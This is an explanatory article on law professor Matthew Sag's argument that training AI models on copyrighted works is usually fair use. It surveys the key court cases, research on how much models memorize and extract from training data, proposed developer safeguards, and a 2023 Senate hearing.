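# Matthew Sag on copyright, fair use and training generative AI

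## The principle of nonexpressive use

Matthew Sag is a law professor at Emory University who works on copyright and artificial intelligence. Since 2009 he has written about machines that must copy books, web pages or pictures to analyze them, and courts in the United States and abroad have cited that work. He is best known for arguing that training an AI model on copyrighted works without permission is usually legal in the United States, because the copying does not ordinarily carry any author's writing or art to a new audience. Authors, publishers and artists who have sued AI companies disagree. In October 2026 Sag submitted a brief supporting neither party in the consolidated copyright cases against OpenAI in New York, as an amicus curiae (an outsider who offers the court an argument).

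### What copyright protects

Copyright gives the author of a book, song or photograph control over its expression, meaning the particular words, notes or image. Anyone may use the rest to make something new, including the facts in a biography, the idea behind a novel or a painter's style. If a historian spends ten years finding out what happened on a voyage, copyright protects the wording of the resulting book but not the events it describes.

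The Copyright Act also gives authors the exclusive right to reproduce their works. Read on its own, that right would make almost any unlicensed copy an infringement, including a copy that no human being ever looks at. Fair use keeps the rule from going that far. Section 107 of the Act tells courts to weigh four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
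2. the nature of the copyrighted work (a novel gets more protection than a factual report);
3. how much of the work the user took, and how important that part was;
4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

Courts have no formula for combining the four factors. In practice, the first and fourth, purpose and market effect, matter most, and disputes over purpose are often about whether a use is "transformative", meaning that it has a further purpose or a different character from the original's. Judge Pierre Leval proposed the term in a 1990 article, and the Supreme Court adopted it in 1994 in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose*, when it held that a rap group's commercial parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" could be fair use. The parody mocked the song, and people who wanted Orbison's ballad would still buy the original. The two factors therefore tend to favor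 the same side, because the further a use gets from the original's purpose, the less likely it is to take the original's customers.

### Sag's argument

Nonexpressive use is Sag's term for copying that does not communicate the author's original expression to a new audience. The argument for treating it as fair use has four steps.

1. Copyright protects authors' interest in communicating their original expression to the public.
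2. Some technical copying communicates none of that expression. A machine copies the work, software counts or compares what is in it, and people see only the result.
3. Such copying does not replace the original, since nobody can read or enjoy the work by way of the result.
4. It is therefore normally fair use, unless it does some other serious harm to the work's market.

A skeptic should start with step 1, because the reproduction right does not require that a copy reach anyone. It covers even a copy kept in a locked server room. Sag answers that Congress made the right subject to fair use, and that the freedom to use facts and ideas would be of little use if a copyright owner could block every copy needed to extract them. This seems to explain correctly why courts have been lenient with this kind of copying. But it is an argument about the purpose of copyright, and a judge who starts from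 the wording of the reproduction right need not accept it.

The argument goes back to Sag's "Copyright and Copy-Reliant Technology" (2009). The paper grouped together search engines, plagiarism detectors, reverse engineering of software and Google's library scanning, which looked at the time like separate legal problems. Sag called them copy-reliant technologies because they must copy whole works to function, although they do not read or enjoy them as a person would. He asked whether nonexpressive copying of an entire work should infringe at all, and whether the cost of finding and bargaining with millions of owners justified allowing such copying unless an owner opted out. He later co-wrote briefs in the two big library-scanning cases on behalf of digital humanities scholars, who study literature statistically.

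"Copyright Safety for Generative AI" (2023) extended the principle to models that generate text and images. If a researcher may copy a library to run one kind of statistical analysis on it, Sag saw no principled reason to treat training a predictive model on the same copies differently. Generative AI was a harder case because its output can resemble the kind of work copyright protects. The legal scholar Benjamin Sobel had argued that a machine that produces the equivalent of human expression is not making a nonexpressive use. Sag replied that what matters is whether the output contains the *original authors'* expression. On this view, new text that resembles no particular training work is not a problem; otherwise, a scholar would be allowed to mine a library for patterns but not to write about them.

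In the same article, Sag conceded that the nonexpressive rationale would fail if ordinary, foreseeable use of a model produced infringing copies of its training works, which can happen when the model has memorized them. He saw no obvious replacement for that rationale outside noncommercial research.

By 2026 Sag had made the market condition in step 4 explicit. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, Sag (2026) wrote that technical copying that communicates no original expression to a new audience is fair use "in the absence of a significant countervailing market harm". He presented this as the rule courts had been applying for two decades.

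### The cases behind it

The principle rests mainly on four appellate decisions. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), Accolade, a competitor, wanted to sell games for Sega's Genesis console without accepting Sega's license terms. Its engineers copied the code in Sega's game cartridges, turned it back into a form that programmers can read, and worked out what a cartridge needs for the console to run it. Then they wrote their own games. Lawyers call this intermediate copying because the copy is a step toward a product that does not itself contain the protected work. The Ninth Circuit held that the copying was fair use because Accolade had a legitimate reason to study the console's functional requirements, which copyright does not protect, and had no other way to learn them.

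In *A.V. v. iParadigms* (2009), high school students sued the owner of Turnitin, the plagiarism detector, for storing their essays in full. Turnitin compared each new paper with its archive and gave the teacher a report on how much of the paper matched earlier writing. The Fourth Circuit found that this use had nothing to do with the essays' expressive content. The students could not show that the archive substituted for their work in any market.

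*Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014) fits Sag's principle best. A group of universities had let Google scan their library collections and pooled the scans in a digital repository called HathiTrust, which held more than ten million works by the time of the appeal. Many were still in copyright, and the libraries had not asked for permission. They used the scans to run a full-text search. If a scholar searches for "cholera", the results for a novel still in copyright show the page numbers on which the word occurs and how often it occurs on each, but none of the book's text.

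The Second Circuit considered the fair use factors in turn. It called the searchable database "a quintessentially transformative use" because a list of page numbers serves a different purpose from a novel and barely resembles it. Given this difference in purpose, the creative nature of many of the books carried little weight. The libraries had copied entire books, but the court found this reasonable because an index covering only half a book would be of little use. The authors argued that they might eventually have sold licenses for this kind of search. The court answered that lost revenue counts under the fourth factor, market harm, only when the new use substitutes for the original, which a word search does not.

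The ruling on search follows all four steps of Sag's argument. HathiTrust copied the books in full, but searchers saw none of their expression, so the copies did not substitute for the books and the use was fair. Expressive uses can be fair too. HathiTrust also gave readers who cannot use print access to the full text of books, and the court held that this was fair use even though it was not transformative, in part because Congress had named access for blind readers as an example of fair use when it passed the Copyright Act.

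*Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), usually called *Google Books*, went a little further because the search results displayed some of the books' text. Google had scanned more than 20 million books for a commercial search engine, which showed up to three "snippets" per search, each about an eighth of a page. Google permanently blocked part of every book and showed no snippets from works such as dictionaries, where an eighth of a page might be all the reader wants. The Second Circuit held that the search was transformative and that the snippets were too scattered to substitute for a book. Because snippets are protected expression shown to the public, the case supports Sag's principle only for the scanning and the index. The court's treatment of snippets rests on ordinary fair use reasoning about how much of a work a defendant may show.

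### The Warhol objection

The Copyright Alliance, a coalition of copyright owners, filed a brief against OpenAI and the other defendants in the same New York litigation in October 2026. The brief responds to the defendants, not to Sag, but they rely on the same cases he does. It mainly argues that these earlier decisions are distinguishable, because fair use depends on the facts of each case and has produced no categorical holdings, and that the Supreme Court "significantly undermined" them in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023).

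In *Warhol*, Andy Warhol had made silkscreens from Lynn Goldsmith's photographic portrait of the musician Prince, and after Prince's death the Warhol Foundation licensed one to a magazine for a tribute issue. The Foundation argued that Warhol had given the photograph a new meaning, but the Court held that this was not enough. Goldsmith also licensed pictures of Prince to magazines, so on the first factor the two uses had substantially the same purpose, and the Foundation's use was commercial. After *Warhol*, a defendant who points to something new in the result must also explain why the purpose differs.

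Sag argues that the question is still whether the copying supersedes the original, and that copying does not do so if it shows no one the author's expression. His brief cites *Warhol* in arguing that AI training was "profoundly transformative". This is a good answer for the library cases. The magazine's readers saw a version of Goldsmith's portrait, whereas a HathiTrust searcher sees page numbers, and the *Warhol* majority itself quoted *Google Books* to explain why a distinct purpose makes substitution less likely. Since *Warhol*, two trial courts have also held that training language models on books was fair use, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*.

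The claim that the old cases are distinguishable is harder to answer. A search index sends people to the book, while a chatbot produces prose that some people will read instead of a book. Sag can reply, as he did to Sobel, that copyright does not guard against new noninfringing text. The courts did not have to decide that in any of the four appellate cases, because none of the defendants had a system that generated prose.

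### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The hardest test of the principle involved another machine that did not write text. Ross Intelligence, a startup, wanted to let lawyers search case law by asking questions in plain English. It competed with Westlaw, the legal database owned by Thomson Reuters. Anyone can freely copy judges' opinions, but Westlaw adds headnotes, which are its editors' short summaries of the points of law in each opinion, and links each headnote to the passage it came from.

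Montgomery-Reeves (2026) describes the copying for the appeals court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*. Ross hired a company, LegalEase, to write about 25,000 training memos. Each memo paired a legal question with four to six passages from judicial opinions, graded as great, good, topical or irrelevant answers. The drafters used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to write the questions, because the headnotes offered "an easy way" to frame them. The passages marked "great" were most often those Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross converted the memos into machine-readable form and trained its software to recognize which passages answer which questions. The trial court found that 2,243 of the questions followed a headnote so closely, and the underlying opinion so loosely, that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying.

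Ross's users typed a question and got back excerpts from a bank of about ten million judicial opinions. Under Sag's test, Ross seems to win easily, because it copied whole headnotes for training but showed users only text that nobody owns. Tushnet's *A couple of Third Circuit amicus briefs* (2025) announced a brief supporting Ross, which she had joined with fellow law professors Sag, Edward Lee, Pamela Samuelson and Christopher Sprigman and which argued that the training was fair use.

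Ross had already lost in the trial court. Judge Stephanos Bibas (2025) had first left fair use for a jury, then revised his ruling and decided most of the case for Thomson Reuters. According to the law firm Lerner David's summary, *AI Training Held To Constitute Copyright Infringement*, he found that Ross had not made the headnotes accessible to the public and counted this for Ross under the third factor. Bibas thus accepted part of what Sag's principle asks for, but he still rejected the defense. He read *Sega* and similar decisions as cases about computer code, where a competitor has to copy to reach the unprotected ideas underneath. Ross had no such need, because anyone could read the law in the opinions. Sag found the reasoning puzzling and pointed out on his website, in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025), that the judge had passed over the plagiarism-detection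 and library cases.

The Third Circuit affirmed on September 29, 2026. Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She wrote that the headnotes were creative enough for copyright and that Ross had aspired to compete directly with Westlaw by using them "for a highly similar purpose". Ross ran advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, its executives hoped it would serve as a substitute, and some law firms switched. Thomson Reuters had also trained its own AI search function on the same headnotes.

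This is a real problem for the principle because a "highly similar purpose" concerns the first factor, where nonexpressive copying is supposed to be strongest. If the court had said only that Ross damaged Westlaw's market, Sag could treat the case as an example of the exception in step 4. Competition alone cannot explain the result, since Accolade competed with Sega and won its case. Part of the explanation is that Accolade had to copy, while Ross copied because it was convenient. The rest depends on how broadly a court describes a purpose. On a narrow description, Ross turned headnotes into statistical patterns, while Westlaw publishes them for people to read. On a broad one, both companies used headnotes to help lawyers find the right passage in an opinion. The panel chose something close to the broad description, which makes it much less important that no customer of Ross ever saw a headnote.

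It is unclear how far this reaches into generative AI. Montgomery-Reeves noted that Ross's system was not generative because it only returned existing text and created no new expression. Even Thomson Reuters had told the court that its dispute differed from others about AI training (Hughes, 2025, *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying*). A company like OpenAI can argue that a general-purpose chatbot differs in purpose from any one book much more than Ross's search tool differed from Westlaw. Copyright owners can argue that if the fair use defense failed for a tool that returned only public-domain text, it should be weaker for a tool that writes competing text. The Copyright Alliance immediately took the second view in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026).

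Other critics think the case should never have reached fair use. Authors Alliance, a nonprofit for authors who want their work widely read, argued after the appeal, in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), that the panel had misapplied the merger doctrine and done "a disservice to fair use". Under that doctrine, copyright doesn't protect the wording of a fact or idea that can be stated in only a few ways. Authors Alliance's *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2025) had argued at more length against the trial court that the headnotes mostly repeat or lightly paraphrase judges' own words, so they contain hardly any creativity to protect. Bibas had answered that "there are many ways to express points of law from judicial opinions". If Authors Alliance is right, *Ross* is a mistake about headnotes and has little bearing on novels or news articles, whose copyright nobody doubts. That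 would limit how far the case undermines Sag's principle, but it wouldn't show that the panel got fair use wrong.

In November, Ross asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question" (Law360, *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*). The court refused on December 2, 2026, and Ross's lawyers say they will ask the Supreme Court to take the case (Faisal, 2026, *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court After Appeals Court Refuses*). For now, the panel's ruling binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. The OpenAI cases are in New York, where *HathiTrust* and *Google Books* are the binding precedents.

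That may be why Sag says so little about *Ross* in his October brief. He cites it only on page 18, in a part about whether a developer's lawful access to works may matter under the fourth factor. He does not cite it in the pages on transformative purpose, where the Third Circuit's reasoning hurts his argument most.

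## What a model learns from a work and when it memorizes it

Ross's software could only return sentences that judges had already written, but a model such as GPT generates new ones. To call the training of such a model nonexpressive, Sag has to explain what it learns from each work and why its output does not normally reproduce the author's expression.

### Copying the data and adjusting the weights

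To train a model, a developer first downloads millions of books, articles or pictures, cleans them up and stores them as a dataset. Sag accepts that this is copying and that the developer needs fair use to justify it. He thinks the next stage is different. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Sag (2023) used GPT-3, an early OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, to explain it. The parameters carry the weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what the model produces.

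A model's weights start out more or less random. Given the phrase "one of the most common [blank]", the model is as likely to fill the gap with "watermelon" or "harmonica" as with "misconceptions". Training strengthens the weights that improve the guess and weakens those that make it worse. After training on a vast number of passages, the model rates "misconceptions" far above "watermelon", and this change doesn't come from any single source. Sag therefore compares the model to a student who learns from books rather than a scribe in a monastery who copies them. He told the senators that if the model works as intended, all the copying happens while the developer assembles and prepares the dataset. He admits in a footnote that the comparison is imperfect, since a student can ask questions while a model only adjusts its parameters to reduce its errors.

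The authors suing OpenAI and Microsoft reject this division. In a brief published by the Authors Guild (2026), they argue that the companies copied the books when they first downloaded them and again in training. They have a point, because training loads the stored texts into a computer's memory, which also makes copies, if only brief ones. Sag used slightly more careful wording in October 2026, writing in *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation* that training "is not copying in any conventional sense" and that any one work's influence on the model is typically "microscopic". The dispute makes little difference, because the developer needs fair use for the dataset anyway and builds the dataset in order to train on it.

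Sag's 2023 article makes the same point with coffee cups. If a training set held only one picture labeled "coffee cup", he wrote, the model would in effect store a compressed copy of that picture and reproduce it on request. With thousands of cups, it learns what they have in common. Sag asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for "a cup of coffee that is also a portal to another dimension" and compared the result with 19 cups from the training data. The new cup was round and white with one small handle, like many of the others, but did not closely match any of them. Sag likens this to papier-mâché rather than collage. A collage might infringe because it uses recognizable pieces of other people's pictures, while a papier-mâché figure is made from printed pages but nobody would mistake it for one of them.

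The article describes the technology imprecisely. It calls GPT-3 an autoencoder, a model that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. GPT models instead predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), as Sag says elsewhere. Stable Diffusion does contain an autoencoder, but it makes a new picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. The error has little effect on the legal argument. If anything, the plaintiffs would have a stronger case if a model did work by compressing and reconstructing its training data.

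### Style and the human comparison

Sobel based his objection partly on the resemblance between human and machine writing, but he also pointed out in 2017 that machine learning can get value from the way authors express ideas, as well as from the facts they report. Sag replied that new noninfringing expression "shows that the system is working", since copyright is meant to produce new works. He conceded in a footnote that those works might still count against the developer under the fourth factor if they indirectly replaced the originals.

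Robert Brauneis, a law professor at George Washington University, took the objection much further in 2024. He argued that Sag and other scholars use "expression" for three different things:

- the individual creative choices in a work, such as a deliberate misspelling or a color scheme;
- a group of those choices large enough that copying it would make a new work infringing;
- the reaction that a person has to the work.

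Brauneis argued that training makes heavy use of the individual choices, and his evidence poses a problem for the coffee cup example. Developers trained Stable Diffusion on LAION, a collection of links to captioned images. The captions name styles such as cubist and impressionist, along with thousands of artists, many of them still working. One picture with "cup" in its caption is a surrealist sketch by Jacek Yerka of a castle in a teacup. A developer who only wanted to teach a model what cups look like would have excluded it.

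A model's output seldom copies enough of any one work it was trained on to infringe. The same is true of what people write after learning from others' work, but copyright has no general rule that lets them copy whatever they learn from as long as their own writing doesn't resemble it. Human authors usually pay for what they read, directly or indirectly. Unlike a person, a computer has no reaction to a novel. Brauneis thinks excusing the copying for that reason would be bad policy, because it would favor machines over human authors, who cannot learn from a book without also responding to it.

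Brauneis is right about the comparison between a model and a student. It helps explain what happens to the weights, but it doesn't show that the developer may copy the books, because a student who makes an unauthorized copy of a textbook can be liable too. Sag needs the library cases to show that. Style is a harder question. Copyright does not protect a style as such, and in his 2026 brief Sag dismisses "vague assertions" that models "absorb" expressive value. *Sega* doesn't settle the question, because Accolade wanted technical requirements, whereas an artist's style consists of creative choices.

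### The Stable Diffusion study

The coffee cup account describes what a model usually keeps, but sometimes a model memorizes a particular work. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) was the main evidence for this in image models in 2023. Sag calls it the Carlini study, after another of its lead authors.

The researchers picked the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data, because earlier work had found that models are far more likely to memorize duplicates. They used the captions as prompts and generated 500 pictures from each, or 175 million in all. If at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, the researchers treated the repeated picture as probably memorized and compared it with the training images. They confirmed 94 copies with an automatic measure of distance between images, and inspection by eye brought the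 total to 109.

Sag gave the result as 109 near-copies out of 175 million attempts, and as memorization of 0.03% of the sample. The first figure, 0.00006%, makes the problem look smaller than it was, because the 109 are distinct training images and the model produced near-copies of each at least ten times in 500 tries. Anyone who typed one of those images' captions therefore had at least a 2% chance of getting the memorized picture. The 0.03% figure is better, but the sampled images were chosen because they were likely to be memorized, so the rate for a typical image was presumably lower. Both figures describe an old model and are mainly of historical interest.

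Sag took three risk factors from this research, and two of them hold up well. Duplication matters, because the attack mostly succeeded on images that appeared at least 100 times in the training data, though Nasr and colleagues warn that they had deliberately searched for duplicates. The size of the model relative to its data seems to matter too. Google's Imagen had two billion parameters to Stable Diffusion's 890 million and trained for longer on a smaller dataset. It had memorized 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated images that the researchers tested.

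The third factor, unique captions, has less support because the experiment Sag cites didn't test it. According to Sag, the researchers tried the images with the most unusual tags, and Imagen reproduced three of 500 while Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000. But the researchers had selected images for being unlike their nearest neighbors in the dataset, not for their tags. Sag's idea is still plausible, because a phrase that appears with only one picture gives the model little else to associate with it.

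### The Snoopy problem

A near-copy of a whole picture is an easy case, but most disputes involve less exact similarities. Courts then ask whether the two works are substantially similar, meaning alike enough in their protected expression for the second to infringe. When Getty Images sued the maker of Stable Diffusion, it showed the court one of its football photographs next to a similar picture from the model. Sag thought the generated picture probably did not infringe. Its players had similar uniforms and poses, but their bodies were grotesquely distorted, and it lacked the tackle that made the photograph striking.

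Sag then tried to produce infringing images himself. He gave Stable Diffusion the full caption of a stock photograph of orange macaroons beside a cup of coffee, and none of the six results came close to the original. He also tried to recreate Salvador Dalí's *Three Young Surrealist Women Holding in Their Arms the Skins of an Orchestra*, four times in Stable Diffusion and four times in Midjourney, another image generator. All eight pictures looked like Dalí knockoffs, but none looked much like the painting.

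Cartoon characters were much easier to reproduce. Both generators produced a recognizable Snoopy from a prompt about Snoopy lying on a red doghouse with Christmas lights, and a recognizable Mickey Mouse from "classic style mickey mouse winking". Sag could not match any of the Snoopy images to a particular drawing but concluded that they probably infringed anyway. Midjourney also reproduced Banksy's stencil of a girl reaching for a heart-shaped balloon, even when the prompt left out Banksy's name.

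The explanation is partly legal, because courts treat a distinctive character almost as if it were a work in its own right. In *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015), a case about replica Batmobiles, the Ninth Circuit asked whether the character has physical as well as conceptual qualities, whether consistent traits make it recognizable wherever it appears, and whether it is especially distinctive. An owner who can show that someone closely copied the character doesn't have to identify which comic strip the copy came from, and the court can ignore differences in the rest of the picture.

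The training process is the other part of the Snoopy problem. If a model learns from a thousand different pictures labeled "Snoopy", it picks up whatever stays the same in all of them, which is very close to what is protected under the Ninth Circuit's test. The problem is therefore more than an exception for famous cartoons. When a model learns what many pictures of coffee cups have in common, it leaves each photographer's expression behind, but the features common to pictures of Snoopy are themselves the expression, so the abstraction that Sag relies on to defend training produces the infringing picture.

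Sag's tests were small, and he chose the prompts. He also argues that a user who gives very detailed instructions is responsible for the result, just as a typist is responsible for using a typewriter to produce an infringing novel. That argument is convincing for a long description of a photograph, but much less so when the user only has to type "Snoopy", because the model supplies the ears, the nose and the rest of the drawing.

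### Whole books

Sag had less evidence about text in 2023. In his informal tests the year before, GPT-3 would continue a *Harry Potter* chapter for several paragraphs if he gave it the first line, but he got nothing similar with popular song lyrics. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues supplied much better evidence in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025, revised July 2026). They tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They drew half the books at random and chose the other half, which included popular titles and books by authors suing Meta.

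The method starts with a passage of 100 tokens. The researchers gave a model the first 50 and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. That is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

The product shrinks fast, so a model that gave each correct token a 90% probability would still get all 50 right only about 0.5% of the time. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extractable if p was at least 0.1%, or one success in a thousand tries. They tested a passage starting every ten characters through each book and calculated how much of the text lay inside at least one extractable passage. As a check, they ran the test on books published after the models' training had ended. For one 2025 novel they found nothing extractable except the copyright notice, so lucky guessing cannot explain the positive results.

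Most models had memorized little or nothing of most books. The main exception was Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model. It had memorized nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*, and extractable passages covered about 96.3% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. On average, though, it had memorized about 0.6% of the passages in Books3, the book collection from which the sample came. The table shows how much of two books the researchers could extract under stricter thresholds. One of the two is *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in *Kadrey v. Meta*.

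| Model | *Harry Potter*, p at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, p at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, p at least 1% | *Sandman Slim*, p at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

These figures measure short passages, and extracting half the book that way would require already having the other half. So the researchers also tried to extract the whole novel at once. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening characters "Mr. and Mrs. D" and let it continue from its own output, supplying only a chapter heading whenever it stopped. It produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Cooper and colleagues call this an extreme case, unlike most of the books they tested. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports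 the near-verbatim recovery of four whole books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model that, unlike Llama, cannot be downloaded.

The study undermines general claims about what "the model" contains. It contradicts any claim by Meta that Llama holds only statistical correlations, but Llama's memorization of *Harry Potter* doesn't show that it also holds Kadrey's novel.

Sag (2026), in *Copyright's Jagged Frontier*, argues that this unevenness compounds with a second one in the law, which protects prose much more narrowly than music. A few notes in common can be enough to infringe a song. In *Bright Tunes v. Harrisongs*, George Harrison lost over "My Sweet Lord" although the court accepted that he had copied an earlier hit unconsciously. In *Williams v. Crichton*, by contrast, a writer of children's stories set in a dinosaur park lost an infringement claim over *Jurassic Park*.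 If a text model and a music model each retain a short fragment of one work, forty words from a long novel will rarely be enough to infringe, but a dozen notes might be the part of the song that everyone remembers. Two developers could therefore train in almost the same way and face very different legal risks. The legal half of this argument is solid, but the technical half has less support for music, which neither the Stable Diffusion study nor the Cooper study measured.

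### Latent copies and realistic outputs

In 2023 Sag wrote that "any more than a trivial amount of memorization jeopardizes any fair use claim" based on nonexpressive use. In October 2026 he called memorization "mostly irrelevant for the fair use inquiry". He now says the relevant question is whether a model ordinarily reproduces protected expression, not what determined researchers can get out of it with extensive adversarial prompting.

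This is less of a reversal than it sounds, because Sag has kept his main test. Both the 2023 article and the Senate testimony asked whether "ordinary and foreseeable uses" of a model produce infringing output, and the article ended by saying that this mattered more than extraction attacks. He dropped the stricter sentence that accompanied the test while the evidence of memorization was getting stronger. He acknowledges the scale of the problem, noting that 0.001% of trillions of tokens is still a big number. Even for one trillion, it comes to ten million tokens, or roughly a hundred novels. Dropping the sentence does narrow what he had conceded. Llama 3.1 70B would have trouble meeting the stricter 2023 standard, but it may pass the 2026 test if hardly anyone uses it to read *Harry Potter*.

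Others go further than Sag in the developers' favor. As Sag reported, the US Department of Justice told the New York court in September 2026 that training language models is fair use, reasoning that training is separate from any infringing output that comes later. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training* likewise argues that memorization inside a model should not infringe unless the model produces an infringing output. Sag cannot fully separate training from outputs. He told the Senate that whether training is nonexpressive "depends on the outputs of the model", and he still thinks that too many infringing outputs would undermine the defense.

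The best argument against his 2026 position is that a model can be a copy even if nobody extracts anything from it. The Copyright Act defines copies as objects from which a work can be perceived or reproduced, "either directly or with the aid of a machine or device". A file that yields *Harry Potter* when a computer runs it seems to fit that definition. Cooper and colleagues think that Llama 3.1 70B may be a derivative work of the novel, meaning an adaptation that needs the owner's permission unless fair use excuses it. They accept that fair use probably protects a model that memorizes a book but generates only noninfringing text. They are less sure that it protects companies that release the weights, because those companies distribute the memorized text along with the model, perhaps a million times. A test based on realistic outputs barely addresses that distribution. The test suits OpenAI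 better, as long as the company keeps its weights on its own servers and users see only what the model writes.

Even for a closed model, researchers need to know what ordinary users get, and Sag admitted in 2023 that the data were not public. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) ran 100,000 prompts written by real users through Stable Diffusion 2.1 and compared the results with about 40% of the training images. Roughly 1,200 outputs, or 1.2%, were similar enough to a training image to be possible duplicates. A high similarity score does not prove infringement, and the model is long out of date. But the rate for these ordinary prompts was far higher than the 0.03% that Sag had taken from a deliberate attack, so the choice of evidence matters.

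## Safeguards for developers and proposals to Congress

Because Sag judges fair use by what a model ordinarily produces, a developer can still strengthen or weaken its defense after copying the training data. A company that stops its model from drawing Snoopy strengthens its claim that the training was nonexpressive, while one that ignores a model that keeps producing infringing pictures may lose the defense. In earlier cases, the Second Circuit took account of the security measures that HathiTrust and Google used to protect their scans. According to Sag, the judges who have ruled on AI training also gave weight to measures that stop a model from producing infringing copies.

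However, the developer copies the books before anyone knows what the model will write. The Copyright Alliance's *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Senate IP Subcommittee's AI Hearing* argues that, without a valid defense, an unlicensed copy infringes when the developer makes it, whatever the model later produces. Safeguards can help establish that defense if they show why the developer copied the works. By that reasoning, a precaution built into training should count for more than a filter added after a lawsuit.

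### The ten best practices

Sag proposed ten practices in his 2023 article, the last four only for image generators. He left open who should adopt them. The Copyright Office could issue them, Congress could write them into a statute, or courts could refer to them.

Four of the practices concern the training data. The first is to remove duplicates, because duplication is the risk factor for memorization that has the strongest evidence. This also reduces privacy risks and makes training cheaper, but it is difficult because works quote each other and exist in several versions. A developer could delete every spare copy of *Harry Potter* and still have long passages of it from other websites. Deduplication also doesn't solve the Snoopy problem, because different drawings of Snoopy are not duplicates.

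Sag also recommends that developers of image generators edit the captions in their training data. They should remove exact dates, places and people's names, so that no phrase is tied to only one picture, and replace the names of artists, trademarks and characters with general descriptions. A picture of Snoopy would then teach the model something about black-and-white cartoon dogs. Among artists, Sag cites the fantasy painter Greg Rutkowski, whose name was one of the most popular prompts in early 2023. Sag thinks Rutkowski has no copyright in his style but suffers real harm when tens of thousands of imitations crowd his own work out of search results. Most users typed his name just to get polished fantasy art, so Sag expected almost no loss from removing it. The loss would be larger for characters, because a model trained without Snoopy's name can't draw him on request, even for a lawful parody.

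The fourth data practice is to leave watermarked pictures out of the training data, and to use further training and filters to keep watermarks out of what the model generates. The main concern is trademarks, since a stock agency's mark on a generated picture could mislead people about its source. Sag thought developers would lose very little by excluding watermarks.

Two of Sag's suggestions concern the model itself. He asks developers to consider its size in proportion to the training data, though he gives no ratio. A relatively small model has less room to memorize and must learn abstractions instead. But limiting size could also make a model less capable, since Sag attributes most of the abilities of language models to their scale. He also suggests reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes the better-rated kind more likely.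 Sag prefers this to filtering because a filter needs continued oversight, which ends if the model leaks, as Meta's LLaMA had just done. But a model that has learned not to recite a book may still contain it. Researchers recovered four books almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a finished commercial product.

Three practices apply once people use the model:

- **Filtering outputs.** Sag doubted that a filter could compare every output with all the training data, and most copyright scholars doubt that software can judge fair use. He still expected some filtering to be necessary, because many developers had been slow to address copyright.
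- **Supervision.** No one should leave a model unsupervised if people are likely to use it to infringe in a material way. This is hard to reconcile with releasing the weights for anyone to download.
- **Limits on prompts.** As an alternative to removing names from captions, an operator could refuse prompts that invoke a single artist or character but allow mixtures, which leaves some room for parody. It could also rewrite "in the style of Greg Rutkowski" as a general description of romantic fantasy art.

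The remaining practice is to keep detailed records of the works and where they came from. Copyright owners need these records to tell whether a developer has followed the other nine practices, although the records don't prevent copying themselves.

Sag rejected the simplest safeguard, which is to train only on works that are out of copyright or whose owners have agreed. He accepted that this would minimize the legal risk and that developers could probably do it, since they already filter out toxic material, but he objected to the model it would produce. Very little written since the Great Depression is in the public domain. Works under open licenses are newer, but many of those licenses require crediting the author, which a language model cannot do, and the authors who choose them are not a representative group.

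### The Senate hearing

On July 12, 2023, Sag took his argument to the Senate's intellectual property subcommittee, chaired by Chris Coons. The transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2024), records four other witnesses:

- Ben Brooks of Stability AI, the maker of Stable Diffusion;
- Dana Rao of Adobe;
- Karla Ortiz, an artist who has worked on Marvel films;
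- Jeffrey Harleston, general counsel of Universal Music Group.

Sag told the senators that training is usually fair use, but that a company that fails to adopt best practices may undermine its defense. He saw no need for a major overhaul of copyright law. If Congress did legislate, he said, it should clarify how existing fair use law applies, because overly strict rules would send developers abroad. Senator Marsha Blackburn asked whether training could be fair use when the output competes with human work. Sag answered that "commercial replacement should not be the test" and that the question was whether the output took too much of an artist's original expression. In his written testimony, he called deepfakes more pressing than any copyright problem and asked for a national law protecting people's voices and likenesses.

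Ortiz testified that AI companies had taken almost all of her work without consent, credit or compensation. She wanted developers to start again with public domain works and license anything they added. Brooks offered an opt-out instead. Stability had received opt-out requests covering more than 160 million images and was applying them to its next models. Ortiz replied that companies should have to ask first, because training on a work cannot be undone and an artist may not know how to write the file used to opt out of web crawling, or even that her work is in the data.

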